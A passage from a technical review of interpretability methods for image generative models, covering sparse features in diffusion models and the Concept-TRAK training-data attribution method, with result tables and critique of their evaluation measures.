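
where a is the strength of the change. Adding the feature only at some positions limits the direct change to those positions.

Training doesn't give the features names, so the researchers had GPT-4o caption them. They showed it pictures in which a feature was inactive, a series in which it grew stronger, and the pictures in which it was strongest. Masked copies showed where the feature was active. GPT-4o named feature 9 of one block "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses". The captions were satisfactory only for the block that most influences composition, because the features in the other blocks had subtler effects.

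Surkov and colleagues tested three properties of the features in that block. They used CLIP to measure the similarity between two images or between an image and a caption.

| Property | Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Similarity between pictures that strongly activate the same feature | 0.76 | 0.57 for random pictures |
| Causality | Similarity between the caption and a picture made from an empty prompt with the feature switched on | 0.19 | 0.21 for pictures that strongly activate the feature |
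| Sensitivity | Share of pictures from matching prompts in which the feature is active | 60% | 6% for the random baseline |

The causality test is the most convincing, because GPT-4o had not seen the pictures from the empty prompt when it wrote the captions. The sensitivity test had many misses, which could come from a bad caption or from a picture that doesn't follow its prompt. These scores are averages over features, so they don't show how well the eyewear feature works.

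Removing glasses through the composition block could change much of the rest of the picture. When the researchers greatly weakened features in that block, the colour of pixels changed by an average of 148 out of a possible 765 where the feature was active, and by 116 where it was inactive. In the block that mainly controls colour and texture, the averages were 125 and 27. (The paper labels the two figures in each pair the other way round, but this is probably a mistake, because it concludes that features in the colour and texture block act more strongly inside the active area.)

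In a larger test, the researchers generated pairs of pictures from the same noise but with prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". They moved features from one picture's generation into the other's, then measured how closely the result matched the new prompt and how much of the original it preserved. Sparse features balanced these two goals better than single neurons or the full difference in activations for eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting an object, because the object often moved elsewhere in the picture. Moving the full difference also worked well, so a large part of the benefit of sparse features is that one can transfer part of a change and see which features it involves.

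Naming features with a language model has the same weaknesses as in LatentExplainer, which also covers diffusion models.

### Which photographs taught the model about glasses?

Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, trace a concept back to the training data. A company that owns a cartoon character, for example, may want to know which pictures taught a diffusion model to draw it. The method builds on influence functions, which estimate how a training example affects a model without retraining it:

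Influence = g_c · H⁻¹ gᵢ

The gradient gᵢ describes how training example i changes the model's weights, and g_c describes the change that would strengthen the concept. If the two changes point in similar directions, the example probably helped the model learn the concept. The matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss and corrects for some weight changes mattering more than others.

Earlier methods, such as TRAK, measure influence on the whole generated picture. To isolate one concept, Concept-TRAK compares the network's noise predictions for two prompts, such as "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing". The difference between the predictions represents Pikachu, and g_c is the gradient that would push the network further in that direction. gᵢ is the gradient that would push it towards the training picture. The method also scales the gradients from different noise levels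 to the same length, so that no level dominates.

Testing an attribution method requires examples whose source is known. Park and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on red and blue triangles and circles, but left out all red triangles. The model could still generate red triangles, so it must have learned the shape from blue triangles and the color from red circles. For each generated picture, Precision@10 is the share of the ten highest-ranked training pictures that show the concept being tested.

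| Method | Shape, familiar combinations | Colour, familiar combinations | Shape, red triangles | Colour, red triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-TRAK | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| DAS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| D-TRAK | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| TRAK | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Familiar combinations are an easy test because a method can succeed by finding similar pictures. For a blue circle, a list of ten blue circles matches it in both shape and colour, even if the method can't distinguish the two properties. For a red triangle, every training picture shares at most one of the two properties, so a method that returns one list for the whole picture can average at most 0.5. DAS and D-TRAK scored exactly 0.5 by listing blue triangles. Concept-TRAK can do better because it makes a separate list for each concept.

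Park and colleagues repeated the test on CelebA-HQ, leaving out all smiling men with glasses.

| Method | Eyeglasses, familiar combinations | Eyeglasses, smiling men with glasses | Average of three attributes, smiling men with glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-TRAK | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| DAS | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| D-TRAK | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| TRAK | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Each training photograph shares at most two of the three attributes with the new faces, so a single list can average at most 0.67, and DAS again reached that limit. The comparison therefore mainly shows the benefit of asking about one concept at a time. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the older methods were not designed for this task. When Park and colleagues averaged over 256 generated faces with glasses and otherwise random attributes, DAS, D-TRAK and Concept-TRAK all scored 1.00 for eyeglasses.

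The results for new combinations may also be based on very few pictures. Park and colleagues describe 16 test pictures per combination, but every individual score for a new combination is a multiple of 0.1. That pattern fits a single list of ten better than an average over 16 lists, unless they rounded the scores.

A more basic limitation is that Precision@10 measures whether the photographs show a concept, not whether the model learned the concept from them. Searching CelebA-HQ for the label "eyeglasses" would score close to 1.00 without using the model. Removing the listed photographs and retraining would be a more direct test, but Park and colleagues argue that it would reveal little for faces, because the model could learn glasses from the remaining photographs. For large text-to-image models, retraining would cost too much.

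The measure can also penalise a correct answer. On Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, Concept-TRAK scored 0.93 for cats but only 0.19 for jaguars, and some of the pictures it listed for jaguars showed tigers. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned about jaguars partly from similar animals, in which case some of the tigers belong on the list.

### Which definitions survive?

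| Definition for a VAE | In a GAN | In a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Concept vector | Survives if one labels generated pictures | Moves to the activations of a chosen block |
| Concept score | Survives for generated pictures | Becomes a feature's strength at each position |
| Concept saliency map | Needs an encoder that inverts the generator | Gives way to a map of where a feature is active |
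| Latent traversal | Survives | Gives way to changing a feature while keeping the noise and prompt |
| Effect on an attribute classifier | Survives | Survives |

Measuring a concept's effect on the output carries over most easily because it only requires comparing a picture with the change to one without it. Concept saliency maps are harder to apply because they explain how an encoder processes a photograph, and a picture generated from noise has no such input. A feature's activation map looks similar to a saliency map, but it shows where the network uses the feature, not which pixels would change a score. The concept vector is also less definite in a diffusion model, since the direction for glasses may differ between blocks and denoising steps.

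Tracing a concept to its training examples could carry over in the opposite direction, from diffusion models to VAEs. Influence functions need only gradients, and Park and colleagues describe a version in which a classifier, rather than a prompt, defines the concept. With a glasses classifier applied to decoded faces, one could try to identify which CelebA photographs led an ordinary VAE to generate glasses.
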